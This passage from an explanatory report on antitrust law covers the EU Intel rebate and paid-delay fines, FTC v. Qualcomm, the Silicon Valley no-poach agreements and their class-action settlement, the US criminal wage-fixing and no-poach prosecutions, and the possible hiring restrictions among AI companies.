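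The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2017. As the General Court of the European Union (2022) later interpreted the ruling, loyalty rebates are presumed harmful under EU law, but a dominant firm can submit evidence that its rebates could not have restricted competition, as Intel had done. The Commission must then examine at least how dominant the firm is, how much of the market the rebates cover, the rebates' conditions, size and duration, and whether the firm had a strategy to exclude equally efficient rivals. It does not always have to run the as-efficient-competitor test, but the test had played an important part in the Intel decision, so the General Court had to consider Intel's criticisms of it.

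The second time, in January 2022, Intel won on the rebates. *The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision imposing a fine* (General Court of the European Union, 2022) summarises the flaws in the evidence for each customer.

| Customer | Problem with the Commission's proof |
|---|---|
| Dell | Intel's evidence cast doubt on the estimate of the contestable share |
| HP | The Commission had not shown exclusion for the whole period |
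| NEC | It used the wrong value for the rebate and applied the result for one quarter to three years |
| Lenovo | It made mistakes in valuing benefits that Intel gave in forms other than cash |
| Media-Saturn | It applied NEC's result for one quarter to five years, with no explanation |

The presumption of innocence applied, so any remaining doubt counted in Intel's favour. The doubt about Dell's contestable share mattered because, in the worked example, four more contestable chips would let the rival compete. The General Court also found that the Commission had not properly considered how much of the market the rebates covered or how long they lasted.

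The judges accepted that Intel had made the rebates conditional on exclusivity, but held that the Commission had not proved that they could shut out an equally efficient rival. They annulled the entire €1.06 billion fine because they could not tell how much of it was for the payments to hold back AMD machines.

The Commission appealed and lost on every ground on 24 October 2024, which ended the rebate case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024) explains that the judges did not have to look for other reasoning to save the decision if the Commission had not set it out coherently. Paul, Weiss' *Intel Wins Landmark Case as ECJ Clarifies the Legal Analysis* (2024) calls the judgment pivotal for the Commission's burden of proof. The Commission can still bring rebate cases, but if it relies on this test, it needs solid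 figures for each customer and for the whole period.

### Why the fine for paid delays survived

Intel argued in the same proceedings that the Commission should also have tested whether its payments to hold back AMD machines could exclude an efficient rival. ACT, a trade association supporting Intel, said that these payments were a form of exclusivity payment. The General Court of the European Union disagreed, because HP, Acer and Lenovo had to take specific steps against AMD products, such as cancelling a launch, in return for the money, and because the 2017 ruling had dealt only with loyalty rebates. Intel did not appeal this part of the 2022 judgment, so the finding that these payments broke the law became final.

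ACT was right that both kinds of payment rewarded customers for avoiding AMD. But a loyalty rebate also makes the dominant firm's own product cheaper and may be just hard price competition, so a court needs evidence about prices and costs to tell whether it is. Postponing a notebook with AMD chips does not make Intel's chips cheaper or better, so the judges had no benefit to weigh against the harm.

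In September 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376.4 million for these payments alone. It took 4% of Intel's 2006 European sales of desktop and notebook processors, which were a little under €3 billion, and multiplied the result by 3.16 to reflect how long the conduct had lasted. Intel objected that the new fine was 35.5% of the original one, even though the restrictions had affected only 8.2% of the computers in the original case.

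That argument had some success. On 10 December 2025, the General Court of the European Union announced that it had upheld the decision but cut the fine to €237.1 million (*Microprocessors market*, 2025). In the full judgment, the judges described the payments as "openly anticompetitive conduct" and called the Commission's amount lawful (*Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber)*, 2025). But they thought a 37% reduction was fairer, because the restrictions affected a relatively modest number of computers and 12 months had passed between those on HP and those on Lenovo.

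*Intel antitrust saga to continue as company appeals again* (Crofts, 2026) reported that Intel had appealed again, while the Commission accepted the reduction in the fine. MLex's *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published* (2026) reported the official notice of the appeal in April. Only the fine remains in dispute, because the finding against Intel is final.

### FTC v. Qualcomm

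Qualcomm was the leading seller of modem chips, which connect a phone to the mobile network. It also owned many patents that every phone has to use to follow the network standards, and it had promised to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It sold modem chips only to phone makers that had already licensed its patents, a policy known as "no license, no chips". These phone makers paid Qualcomm a royalty on every phone, including those with another company's modem.

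The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017. The agency alleged that phone makers agreed to excessive royalties because they could not risk losing Qualcomm's chips, and that the excess worked like a tax on rival modems. It also objected to Qualcomm's refusal to license its patents to rival chip makers, and to the large payments Qualcomm had promised Apple in 2011 and 2013 for using its modems.

Lucy Koh, a federal district judge in California, heard the case without a jury and ruled for the FTC in May 2019. She ordered Qualcomm to sell chips without first requiring a patent licence, to license its patents to rivals and to stop making exclusive deals. The Justice Department then took the unusual step of supporting Qualcomm against the FTC. In August 2020 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously reversed Koh's ruling and cancelled her order.

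The Ninth Circuit held that Judge Koh had erred by basing much of her reasoning on harm to phone makers, which were Qualcomm's customers. Charging customers too much does not by itself violate the Sherman Act, so the FTC had to prove harm to competition among modem makers.

The royalty did not meet that standard because it was the same whichever modem a phone maker chose. Suppose, using invented figures, that Qualcomm's modem costs 20, a rival's costs 18, and Qualcomm charges a royalty of 12 when a fair one would be 5.

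| | With Qualcomm's modem | With the rival's modem |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty of 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Royalty of 12 | 32 | 30 |

The rival is cheaper by 2 in both rows. The FTC argued that the extra 7 still hurt rivals, because it raised the total cost of using their chips, cut into their sales and margins, and left them less money for research. The judges thought disputes over the proper price of patents belonged mainly in patent and contract law. They also distinguished the royalty from Microsoft's per-processor fee. A PC maker that installed a rival operating system paid Microsoft for software it was not using, but a phone uses Qualcomm's patents whichever modem is inside.

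The claim over Qualcomm's refusal to license rivals failed because US firms generally have no duty to help their competitors. Qualcomm also did not enforce its patents against rival modem makers, so those makers could sell chips without a licence.

The FTC came closest to winning on the Apple deals. The judges saw some merit in treating them as exclusive dealing, but found that they had not foreclosed a substantial part of the market. Intel was the only serious challenger for Apple's business in those years, and it won orders for the 2016 iPhone. The deals had delayed Apple's switch to Intel by about a year at most, and Apple had ended them before the FTC sued.

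A plaintiff in the western states, including California, therefore has to prove harm in the market where the defendant and its rivals compete. High prices and hostile emails are not enough. If the complaint is about a fee, the plaintiff should be able to show that the fee falls more heavily on people who buy from rivals. An Intel-style loyalty rebate fits that requirement better than Qualcomm's royalty did, because a customer loses the rebate only by buying elsewhere. The plaintiff must still show that the rebates closed off a substantial part of the market to rivals that were ready to supply it.

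The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the FTC did not take it to the Supreme Court. The European Commission had fined Qualcomm €997 million over the Apple payments, but the General Court annulled that decision in June 2022, partly because Apple had no other suitable supplier for most of the modems it needed. South Korea's competition authority fined Qualcomm about 1 trillion won in 2016 over its licensing policy, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023.

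## The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements, 2005 to 2015

Companies that sell different products may still compete to hire the same engineers. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several others secretly agreed to compete less for each other's staff. A no-poach agreement is an agreement between employers not to recruit or hire each other's workers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers such agreements just as it covers agreements between sellers.

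California law gave these companies a particular reason to make no-poach agreements. Most states let employers use non-compete clauses to stop staff from leaving for a rival, but California does not, as Fortune (2015) noted. Asking rivals not to call their engineers gave companies there another way to keep those who had not yet thought of leaving.

### Cold calls and do-not-call lists

In recruiting, a cold call is any direct approach to another firm's employee who has not applied for a job. Some of these companies received huge numbers of applications but still made cold calls, because the specialists they wanted already had jobs and often ignored other kinds of recruiting. Engineers also learned from these calls what other employers would pay.

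Each agreement was between two companies. The dates below come from the Justice Department's three lawsuits, and each agreement was in place by the date given.

| Companies | In place by | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | January 2005 | No cold calls, notice of job offers, no counter-offers |
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | No cold calls |
| Apple and Google | 2006 | No cold calls |
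| eBay and Intuit | 2006 | No recruiting from each other, and eBay would not hire Intuit staff at all |
| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | No cold calls |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google would not cold call Intuit staff |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | No cold calls |

Some of the agreements began earlier. Evidence in the later class action dates the Apple–Google agreement to about March 2005, and Google's records list the same start date for its agreement with Intel.

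Apple and Google put their partners in these agreements on do-not-call lists for recruiters, and Adobe had a list of "Companies that are off limits." According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010), which sets out the complaint and the settlement, none of the five agreements the department challenged was limited to particular jobs, places, products or periods. The companies did not tell their employees about the agreements.

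Lucasfilm and Pixar, two animation studios, went further and restricted the job offers they could make to each other's employees. If Pixar made an offer to a Lucasfilm animator, it had to tell Lucasfilm, which could then raise the animator's pay to keep her. Pixar could not respond with a higher offer. George Lucas, who ran Lucasfilm, later testified that the company could not afford "a bidding war," and Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, said that soliciting staff "messes up the pay structure."

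### Enforcement by chief executives

In August 2014, Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later tried the Qualcomm case, described the emails behind these agreements in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*. She called Apple CEO Steve Jobs "a, if not the, central figure in the alleged conspiracy." When Google tried to recruit from Apple's browser team, Jobs told Google co-founder Sergey Brin that "if you hire a single one of these people that means war." Google stopped recruiting from Apple, and Apple's head of human resources put Google on Apple's "hands-off" list.

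Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, wanted the agreement to cover only senior staff. Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen immediately agreed to cover all employees. He had told colleagues that otherwise Jobs would "deliberately poach Adobe just to prove a point."

In 2007 a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer, and Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive. Google fired the recruiter within the hour as a "public example," and Jobs forwarded the news to an Apple human resources official with a smiley face. Google had also dropped plans for an engineering centre in Paris after Jobs objected to its hiring engineers from Apple there. Three of them had already left Apple, so Google was deferring to Apple on much more than cold calls.

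Some of the executives knew the agreements could cause legal trouble. Schmidt wanted Google's list shared with competitors only verbally, because he didn't want to create "a paper trail over which we can be sued later." Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive, wrote that he had a "handshake" deal with Schmidt and "would not like this broadly known."

Otellini also sat on Google's board. Bill Campbell chaired Intuit's board, was a lead director of Apple and advised Google. He or Jobs helped to arrange each of the six agreements in the class action. NBER's *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion* summarises a study of the court records by the economists Alejandro Herrera-Caicedo, Jessica Jeffers and Elena Prager. They found that a shared leader raised the probability of a no-poach agreement between two firms by 11 percentage points. Firms with shared directors may also have more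 reason to cooperate in other ways, but the emails show Campbell and Jobs making the arrangements.

### Palm and Facebook refuse

Jobs also asked Edward Colligan, the head of the phone maker Palm, for a no-poach agreement and threatened a patent suit if he refused. Colligan answered that the proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal," and that he could not deny people a job at Palm because they worked for Apple. Jobs replied that Apple had far more money for lawyers and advised him to look at Apple's patents before deciding, but Palm still refused.

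Google approached Facebook in March 2008, after Facebook's recruiters began calling the engineers who kept Google's services running. Campbell wrote, "We have to get a truce." Facebook refused too, and kept hiring from Google. In 2010 Google responded by raising every salaried employee's base salary by 10% and giving all staff a $1,000 bonus, which it called the "Big Bang."

Both refusals helped the workers' case. The approach to Palm suggested that Jobs wanted a wider network of agreements than any one pair of companies needed, and Colligan's reply showed that another chief executive had immediately recognised the legal problem. Facebook's refusal provided rarer evidence of how a company in the same labour market responded when a rival kept calling its employees.

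The Big Bang is an imperfect example. Google's head of personnel gave rising departures as one reason for it, but he also thought start-ups lacked the cash to match it and big companies lacked the margins. Google was therefore partly trying to make hiring more expensive for its competitors, and few other companies could have afforded to do the same.

### The government's cases

The Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar on 24 September 2010 and filed a settlement the same day. It alleged that the agreements were naked restraints, meaning they served no purpose except to limit competition, and were therefore illegal under the per se rule.

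The department based this argument on cases about other kinds of competition. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled against two cinema booking agents that had agreed not to solicit each other's customers. In 1991 another upheld the convictions of billboard companies that had agreed not to bid for each other's former sites. The department reasoned that if competitors cannot divide up customers or rented sites, they cannot divide up employees either. It had used the same theory in 1996 against medical training programmes that agreed not to solicit each other's doctors.

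The companies' best defence was that they worked together on products. A firm may hesitate to send its engineers to a joint project if the partner can hire them away. Courts judge a restriction under the rule of reason if it is reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration. But these agreements had no end date and covered every employee, including those not involved in any joint project. The companies had also collaborated successfully with others under narrower restrictions or none. Koh later found that no document linked the agreements to a collaboration, and Chizen admitted that Adobe's agreement with Apple was not limited to their joint projects.

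The companies paid no fine because the department brought a civil case and asked only for an order against the agreements. This was lenient, since the department considered the agreements illegal per se and so could have brought criminal charges. But its 1996 case had also been civil, and it did not announce until 2016 that it would prosecute no-poach agreements as crimes.

The settlement became a consent decree on 17 March 2011, according to the Justice Department's case page for *U.S. v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al*. For five years, the decree barred the companies from agreeing to limit recruiting or hiring in any way, or pressing another company to agree to such limits. They could still restrict recruiting as part of a real collaboration if the restriction named the employees involved and had an end date. Each could also decide independently not to hire from another company. They had to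 brief their managers every year and report any violations. Unlike the Microsoft settlement, this one drew no public comments, according to the Justice Department's *United States’ Motion and Supporting Memorandum to Enter Final Judgment* (2011).

The companies admitted no wrongdoing. eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban* quoted Google as saying there was "no evidence that our policy hindered hiring or affected wages" and that it had dropped the policy in late 2009, once the Justice Department raised concerns.

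In December 2010 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Lucasfilm and settled on similar terms. The department considered the Lucasfilm–Pixar agreement worse than the others because it banned counter-offers.

eBay was the only company to fight the government. The department sued it in November 2012 but left out Intuit, which was already bound by the first decree. eBay asked the court to dismiss the case and lost. The judge held that the agreement, if the department proved it, would be a plain division of the market and could be illegal per se. That ruling supported the department's legal theory but decided nothing about what eBay had done. In 2014 the Justice Department announced a settlement with eBay, again for five years, and California's attorney general settled a parallel case on the same day.

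### How a ban on calls could lower everyone's pay

The federal settlements did not compensate the workers, and they gave them little help in court because a consent decree of this kind does not count as evidence of a violation in a private suit. In 2011 a former Lucasfilm software engineer sued the seven companies in the first two government cases, according to *High-Tech Employees “No-Poach” Antitrust Litigation* by the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, whose lawyers helped lead the case. Four similar suits followed, and the court combined all five as *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, in which eBay was not a defendant.

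To sue as a class, the workers had to show that evidence common to all of them could prove the harm. This was difficult because most of them would never have received a cold call, even without the agreements. If Google would otherwise have called 500 Apple engineers and hired 50, its agreement with Apple might have harmed only those engineers.

The workers and their economist, Edward Leamer, argued that stopping recruiters' calls also held down pay for employees who would never have been called, for two reasons. Someone who gets a call learns what rivals pay, tells colleagues and asks for a raise. The employer also can't easily pay that person much more than others who do the same job, so it has to adjust the whole group's pay.

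The companies' own documents supported much of this. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe grouped jobs into levels, each with a set salary range. A former Apple recruiter said comparing a candidate with the rest of the team mattered most in setting the salary. Intel's director of compensation wrote that the company believed in "treating everyone the same within broad bands." A senior Google executive advised against handling outside offers as "one-off's" and wanted pay that made it hard for anyone to get a better offer elsewhere.

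The companies replied that they would have dealt with outside offers individually, and some of the evidence fits that account better than the workers'. Adobe gave an immediate raise to one star employee who had learned that his college friends earned about $15,000 more. Koh treated this as evidence for the workers, but only one person got the raise. In 2007 Google promised a counter-offer within an hour to any employee with an offer from Facebook. It raised everyone's salary only three years later, after losing many people. A few recruiting calls therefore probably led to individual raises, and heavy recruiting probably led to general ones. A jury would have had to decide how heavily these seven companies would have recruited from each other without the agreements.

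They had other arguments too. Several pairs of the seven companies had no agreement with each other, so a jury might not have found a single conspiracy. Pay for these workers had risen over the decade despite a weak economy. Six defence economists were ready to attack Leamer's methods, and Koh had not yet decided whether the per se rule applied.

In April 2013 Koh refused to certify a class of all employees. That October she certified a narrower class of technical employees, in an 86-page decision that called the evidence "substantial" and "extensive." The Ninth Circuit declined to review it. Leamer estimated the class's lost pay at $3.05 billion. Because antitrust law triples damages, the companies could have faced a judgment of more than $9 billion.

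### The settlement Koh rejected

Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million in 2013, before Koh certified the class. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $324.5 million in April 2014, a month before the trial was due to start. Michael Devine, one of the four workers who represented the class, objected that this was too little.

Koh agreed with him in August 2014 after comparing the offer with the earlier settlements. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar had paid 5% of the class's total salaries and settled for $20 million. The remaining four had paid 95%, so at the same rate they would owe 19 times as much, or $380 million. Their lawyers suggested counting employees instead. The three smaller companies had employed 8% of the class, which gave only $230 million for the other four. Koh rejected that method because every settlement in the case divided the money according to salary.

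She was also troubled that the remaining companies would pay proportionally less than the first three companies had, even though the workers' case had improved. The first three had settled just after she refused to certify a class. Since then the workers had won certification, defeated five motions to end the case without a trial and prevented Leamer's evidence from being excluded. The workers' lawyers defended the deal by citing the risk of losing, but that risk had been greater a year earlier.

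The four companies asked the Ninth Circuit to order Koh to approve the settlement. It scheduled a hearing for March 2015, but by the end of January they had agreed to pay $415 million. Koh approved this in September 2015, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2015), which gives the size of the class as 64,466. Dividing each sum by that number gives these averages before fees:

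| | Total | Per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Leamer's estimate of lost pay | $3,065 million | $47,550 |
| Offer that Koh rejected | $324.5 million | $5,030 |
| Settlement that she approved | $415 million | $6,440 |
| All settlements together | $435 million | $6,750 |

The workers recovered about 14% of the estimated loss. After deductions, the average payment from the $415 million was about $5,770. Koh's refusal to approve the earlier settlement added $90.5 million to the total, or about $1,400 for each worker.

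Only 11 class members objected and 56 opted out. One objector, Albert Smith, wanted a trial regardless of the payout and wrote, "I care only that the companies are found guilty." Because the case settled, no court decided whether the companies had broken the law.

### Later estimates of the effect on pay

Leamer was a paid expert for one side, and no jury ever tested his figure. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, made an independent estimate from salaries that employees reported to Glassdoor. He used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in pay at the colluding companies with the change at other employers. The Justice Department's investigation separated the "before" and "after" periods, because it ended the agreements at a time the companies had not chosen.

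Suppose average pay at the colluding companies rose by 12% after the investigation, while pay for similar jobs elsewhere rose by 6% (both figures are invented). The method would attribute the difference of 6 percentage points to the end of the agreements. Gibson also adjusted for differences between employers and jobs. He found that the agreements had lowered salaries by 5.6% on average and had also reduced stock bonuses and job satisfaction. An earlier version of his study put the effect on salaries at 4.8%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the details of the analysis, but both versions point to a substantial loss.

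The comparison assumes that pay at both groups of companies would have moved together without the agreements. Apple and Google were growing unusually fast around 2010 and might have raised pay faster than other employers anyway, which would make the estimate too high. Google's 10% rise is a particular problem because Facebook, which had never joined the agreements, would have been hiring from Google with or without them. The estimate could also be too low. Adobe and other companies set salaries partly from surveys of what similar firms paid, so the agreements may have held down pay at the employers Gibson used for comparison. Glassdoor's figures come from people who chose to report their pay, and those people may not be typical.

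Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* uses Gibson's result to estimate that affected workers lost about $28,000 each over five years, and at least $3.1 billion in total. That total is almost the same as Leamer's, but this is partly a coincidence, because at $28,000 each it implies about 110,000 workers, far more than the 64,466 in the class. If each class member lost $28,000, the class lost about $1.8 billion, and the settlements covered roughly a quarter of that rather than a seventh.

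The no-poach agreements probably involved more companies than the government sued. Posner and Zheng (2025), in *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy*, count more than forty technology firms with such agreements over three decades. Most of these firms paid nothing in the class action.

Another class member, Loren Kohnfelder, had objected in 2015 that the settlement was too small to discourage companies from making such agreements again. Koh answered that a settlement can deter without covering the whole loss, and that $415 million sent a strong message. Kohnfelder had the better argument on the economists' figures, because even by the lower estimate of the loss, the companies kept about three-quarters of what they had saved on these workers' pay.

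## No-poach and wage-fixing agreements as crimes, 2016 to 2026

The Justice Department had treated the Silicon Valley agreements as civil violations, so no executive risked prison. In October 2016, the department and the FTC issued *Antitrust Guidance for Human Resource Professionals*, which warned employers that the department would now prosecute "naked" no-poach and wage-fixing agreements as felonies and could charge individuals as well as companies. Wage-fixing is an agreement between employers on what they will pay.

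As in the Silicon Valley cases, an agreement is naked unless it is reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration. If two companies design a chip together and agree not to hire each other's engineers on that project until it ends, a court would probably judge that clause under the rule of reason. If they agree never to hire any of each other's employees, the restriction is broader than the project requires, and the per se rule applies.

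Under the guidance, wanting to cut costs is no defence, and neither is having a consultant set the common pay scale. Employers that agree with each other to stop paying for gym memberships are also fixing wages, because benefits are part of pay.

### The prosecutions

In 1926, the Supreme Court unanimously condemned an agreement among shipowners to limit seamen's wages (Hovenkamp 2026, *Antitrust and Worker Welfare*). But the Justice Department brought its first criminal wage-fixing charges only in December 2020, and its first no-poach charges a month later. The department then suffered a string of losses before it won a trial in 2025 (the law firm Weil, *From Capped Pay to Locked Away*).

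| Defendant | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal (Texas) | Wage-fixing | Jury acquitted, April 2022 |
| DaVita (Colorado) | No-poach | Jury acquitted, April 2022 |
| VDA OC (Nevada) | Both | Pleaded guilty, October 2022 |
| Manahe and three others (Maine) | Both | Jury acquitted, March 2023 |
| Patel and five others (Connecticut) | No-poach | Judge acquitted, April 2023 |
| Surgical Care Affiliates (Texas) | No-poach | Government dropped the case, November 2023 |
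| Lopez (Nevada) | Wage-fixing and fraud | Jury convicted, April 2025 |

Neeraj Jindal had owned a company that supplied physical therapists. The indictment alleged that in 2017 he and the owners of competing companies agreed to lower the therapists' pay, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Brings First Criminal Charges for Wage Fixing* (2020). The jury acquitted him of wage fixing but convicted him of obstructing an earlier FTC investigation. A day later, another jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, whom the government had accused of making no-poach agreements with three other companies.

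The guilty plea came from a staffing agency that supplied nurses to schools in Las Vegas. The law firm Troutman called it the department's first criminal conviction for a labour violation of section 1. The agency paid a $62,000 fine and $72,000 in restitution.

### Why the early trials failed

Judges generally let these charges go to trial, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted, but juries were reluctant to convict. Before a trial, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they describe a crime. The judge in Jindal's case held that the allegations did, because a wage is the price of labour and fixing prices is illegal per se. The judge in DaVita's case accepted that employers who divide up workers can break the law in the same way as sellers who divide up customers.

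The government then had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an agreement existed. Juries do not give reasons, but these may have doubted it because of the defence arguments. Jindal's lawyers said he had only proposed lower rates to competitors. The four home-care agency managers in Maine said they had discussed a common wage early in the pandemic but never settled on one, and a written draft remained unsigned. The FTC can bring a civil case over an unsuccessful invitation to collude, but section 1 requires an agreement.

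The judge in the DaVita trial also made conviction harder by telling the jury to convict only if the agreements were meant to end meaningful competition for the workers. One agreement required DaVita employees to tell their boss before the other company would consider them for a job, and the defence showed that people had still changed employers. Under the per se rule, prosecutors do not have to prove that workers lost pay, but evidence that workers moved freely can still persuade a jury that the companies had some other purpose.

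The same kind of evidence persuaded the judge in the Connecticut case to acquit all six defendants. One of them, Mahesh Patel, was a manager at Pratt & Whitney, which makes jet engines and buys engineering work from outside suppliers. The government alleged that from 2011 to 2019 he policed an agreement among the suppliers not to hire each other's engineers. The judge had let the case go to trial, but he ruled once the prosecution had presented its evidence. He found that the agreement had so many exceptions, and so many engineers had moved between the suppliers, that it did not meaningfully divide the labour market. The government cannot appeal such an acquittal.

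The Connecticut ruling is hard to reconcile with the department's view that the Silicon Valley agreements were illegal per se. Most of those agreements banned only cold calls, so a judge who followed the ruling might not see them as a division of the market. A ban on cold calls is therefore much riskier for a company in a civil suit than in a criminal trial.

### The conviction in Las Vegas

Eduardo Lopez managed one of three agencies that together had 90% of the Las Vegas market for nursing care in patients' homes. The Justice Department's *Answering Brief for the United States* (2026) sets out the evidence against him. In March 2016 Nevada's Medicaid programme, which pays for much of this care, announced its first rate increase in seven years. One of the agencies, Maxim, could expect the increase to add about $500,000 a year to its profit if wages stayed the same. Eight days after the announcement,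 Lopez had lunch with the local managers of the other two agencies and then texted his boss that they had "a mutual agreement" on pay.

That September, Lopez proposed $30 to $35 an hour for registered nurses. Dan Lubinsky of Maxim suggested $27 to $30, and Lopez replied, "Sounds like a deal." For a nurse at the top of the range who worked 2,000 hours a year, the $5 difference came to $10,000.

The agreement did not always hold. By May 2019 Lopez, who now had his own agency, was paying up to $33 to hire quickly. Lubinsky considered the deal off and raised Maxim's range to between $28 and $32. The prosecutors had text messages with the agreed rates, Lubinsky's testimony, recordings he had made for the FBI and Lopez's confession. With weaker evidence against it, the defence could have used these increases to argue that there had never been an agreement.

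Prosecutors had Lubinsky's help because Maxim's legal department had discovered the agreement and reported it. In its 2016 guidance, the Justice Department had reminded employers that it will not charge the first qualifying company to report a cartel and cooperate. That policy works best against agreements like this one, in which several companies know enough to expose the others.

The jury also convicted Lopez of fraud for selling his agency for more than $10 million without telling the buyer about the investigation. In November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $550,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *White-Collar Executive Incarcerated for Fixing Nurse Wages and Fraud*. About $2.5 million in restitution went to the buyer, not to the nurses. The judge used Lopez's gain from the sale in calculating the recommended sentence, so the case doesn't show how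 long a prison term wage-fixing alone would bring.

Lopez has appealed. He challenges some of the evidence, the prosecutors' conduct and his sentence, but does not argue that the evidence was too weak to convict him. Koenig (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Denies Bail Pending Nurse Wage-Fixing Appeal* that the Ninth Circuit refused to release him on bail during the appeal.

The verdict helps prosecutors less with no-poach cases, in which no jury has yet convicted anyone. JD Supra's *A Labor of Love* notes that these cases often involve more complicated facts and law. An agreed wage can appear as a number in a text message, but a promise not to recruit may have exceptions or be part of a real business relationship.

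### The 2025 guidelines

In January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, the two agencies replaced the 2016 guidance with *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025). The guidelines keep the threat of prosecution and extend to independent contractors, franchises and software that recommends wages. They also treat a ban on cold calls as a no-poach agreement, even if the companies remain free to hire people who apply. The guidelines have no legal force, so a court can follow the Connecticut ruling instead.

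The FTC approved the guidelines by three votes to two, according to Kozol's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two Republicans who voted against them, agreed in his *Dissenting Statement* that antitrust law protects employees and that employers benefit from guidance, but he objected to a lame-duck commission issuing it. Ferguson became chairman days later and set up a labour task force in February, according to McDermott's *DOJ Secures Conviction in a Criminal Antitrust Labor Market Trial*. The agencies appear to have left the guidelines in place, and the Justice Department's archive marks the 2016 version as replaced.

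### Europe's first no-poach fine

In June 2025 the European Commission fined two food delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, €329 million for making a no-poach agreement, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. It was the Commission's first decision against a cartel in a labour market, according to Ingredients Insight's *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*. Both companies admitted their part and settled. Because the fine covered all three practices, it doesn't show what the penalty for a no-poach agreement alone would be.

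Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo in July 2018 and took control four years later. The shareholders' agreement contained a limited promise not to hire certain employees, which the companies soon widened into a general agreement not to approach each other's staff. The Commission condemned this collusion but did not object to the investment itself. Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission imposes €329m fines on food delivery companies* (2025) notes that the Commission had never before condemned such collusion between companies linked by a minority shareholding.

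### Hiring by AI companies

No public evidence shows a no-poach agreement among AI companies. The closest accusation is in a lawsuit by subscribers, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow down AI development but does not concern hiring (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, September 2026). Meta's very large offers to researchers at OpenAI and other companies in 2025 suggest strong competition for researchers, at least for the best-known ones. But the Silicon Valley agreements lasted for years before the public learned of them, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

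Hiring restrictions are most likely to appear inside larger contracts. Chip designers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, sell to them and hire the same kinds of engineers. The Justice Department and FTC say that business partners can still compete for workers, and cite aircraft makers and their parts suppliers as an example.

For companies in California, the most important precedent is a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision about two nurse staffing agencies, AMN and Aya. AMN used Aya as a subcontractor and barred it from soliciting AMN's staff. The court applied the rule of reason because AMN needed some assurance that its subcontractor would not take its staff. Aya lost because it could not prove harm to competition. An AI developer and its cloud supplier could therefore probably defend a clause limited to the engineers on a joint project, but a broader clause would be much riskier. In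 the Connecticut case, by contrast, a large customer was accused of policing hiring among its suppliers. A chip designer could face the same accusation if it told the companies that depend on it not to hire from each other.

Companies have little current guidance on what counts as a legitimate collaboration. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The FTC has asked the public whether "labor collaborations" need more explanation.

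Employers can also hold down wages by sharing pay data, often through a consultant. Sharing data can break civil antitrust law or help prove a wage-fixing agreement, but it is not a crime in itself. Under the 2016 guidance, an exchange might be lawful if a neutral third party ran it and the data were fairly old, combined and drawn from enough employers to hide each one's figures. According to the law firm Freshfields, the 2025 guidelines appear to have withdrawn the assurance about third parties.

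Combining the data hides individual companies' pay much less well when only a few companies hire a particular kind of specialist. Suppose three AI labs report their average pay for senior researchers, and the consultant gives them the overall average of $900,000 (these figures are invented). A lab that pays $800,000 can work out that the other two average $950,000. If the survey covered only two labs, each could work out the other's exact figure.

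Meat companies have faced most of the recent cases of this kind. In 2023 several poultry processors and a data consultant settled a Justice Department suit over exchanging wage data. One processor has agreed to pay workers nearly $70 million in private settlements, according to Law360's *Wayne-Sanderson Says Wage Claims Blocked By $70M Deal*. Western Livestock Journal's *DOJ denied participation in wage-fixing hearing* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a court refused to let the Justice Department take part in a hearing on wage-fixing claims against beef and pork processors.

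Employers can also restrict their own staff with non-compete clauses, which authorities can challenge without proving an agreement between employers. In 2024 the FTC issued a rule banning most non-competes, but a federal court in Texas set it aside, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The FTC can still challenge particular clauses under section 5 of the FTC Act. Non-competes have been void in California for more than a century, so they mainly affect AI staff elsewhere. Deals in which a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff raise a merger question instead.

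## Google's contracts with phone and browser makers, 2018 to 2026

By the time the US judgment against Microsoft expired in May 2011, Google was licensing its own operating system, Android. It had bought Android's original developer in 2005, as people were starting to move from PCs to phones. Anyone can download Android's source code and change it. But phone makers also wanted Google's own apps, especially the Play Store, where users get most other apps, and Google set conditions for including its apps.

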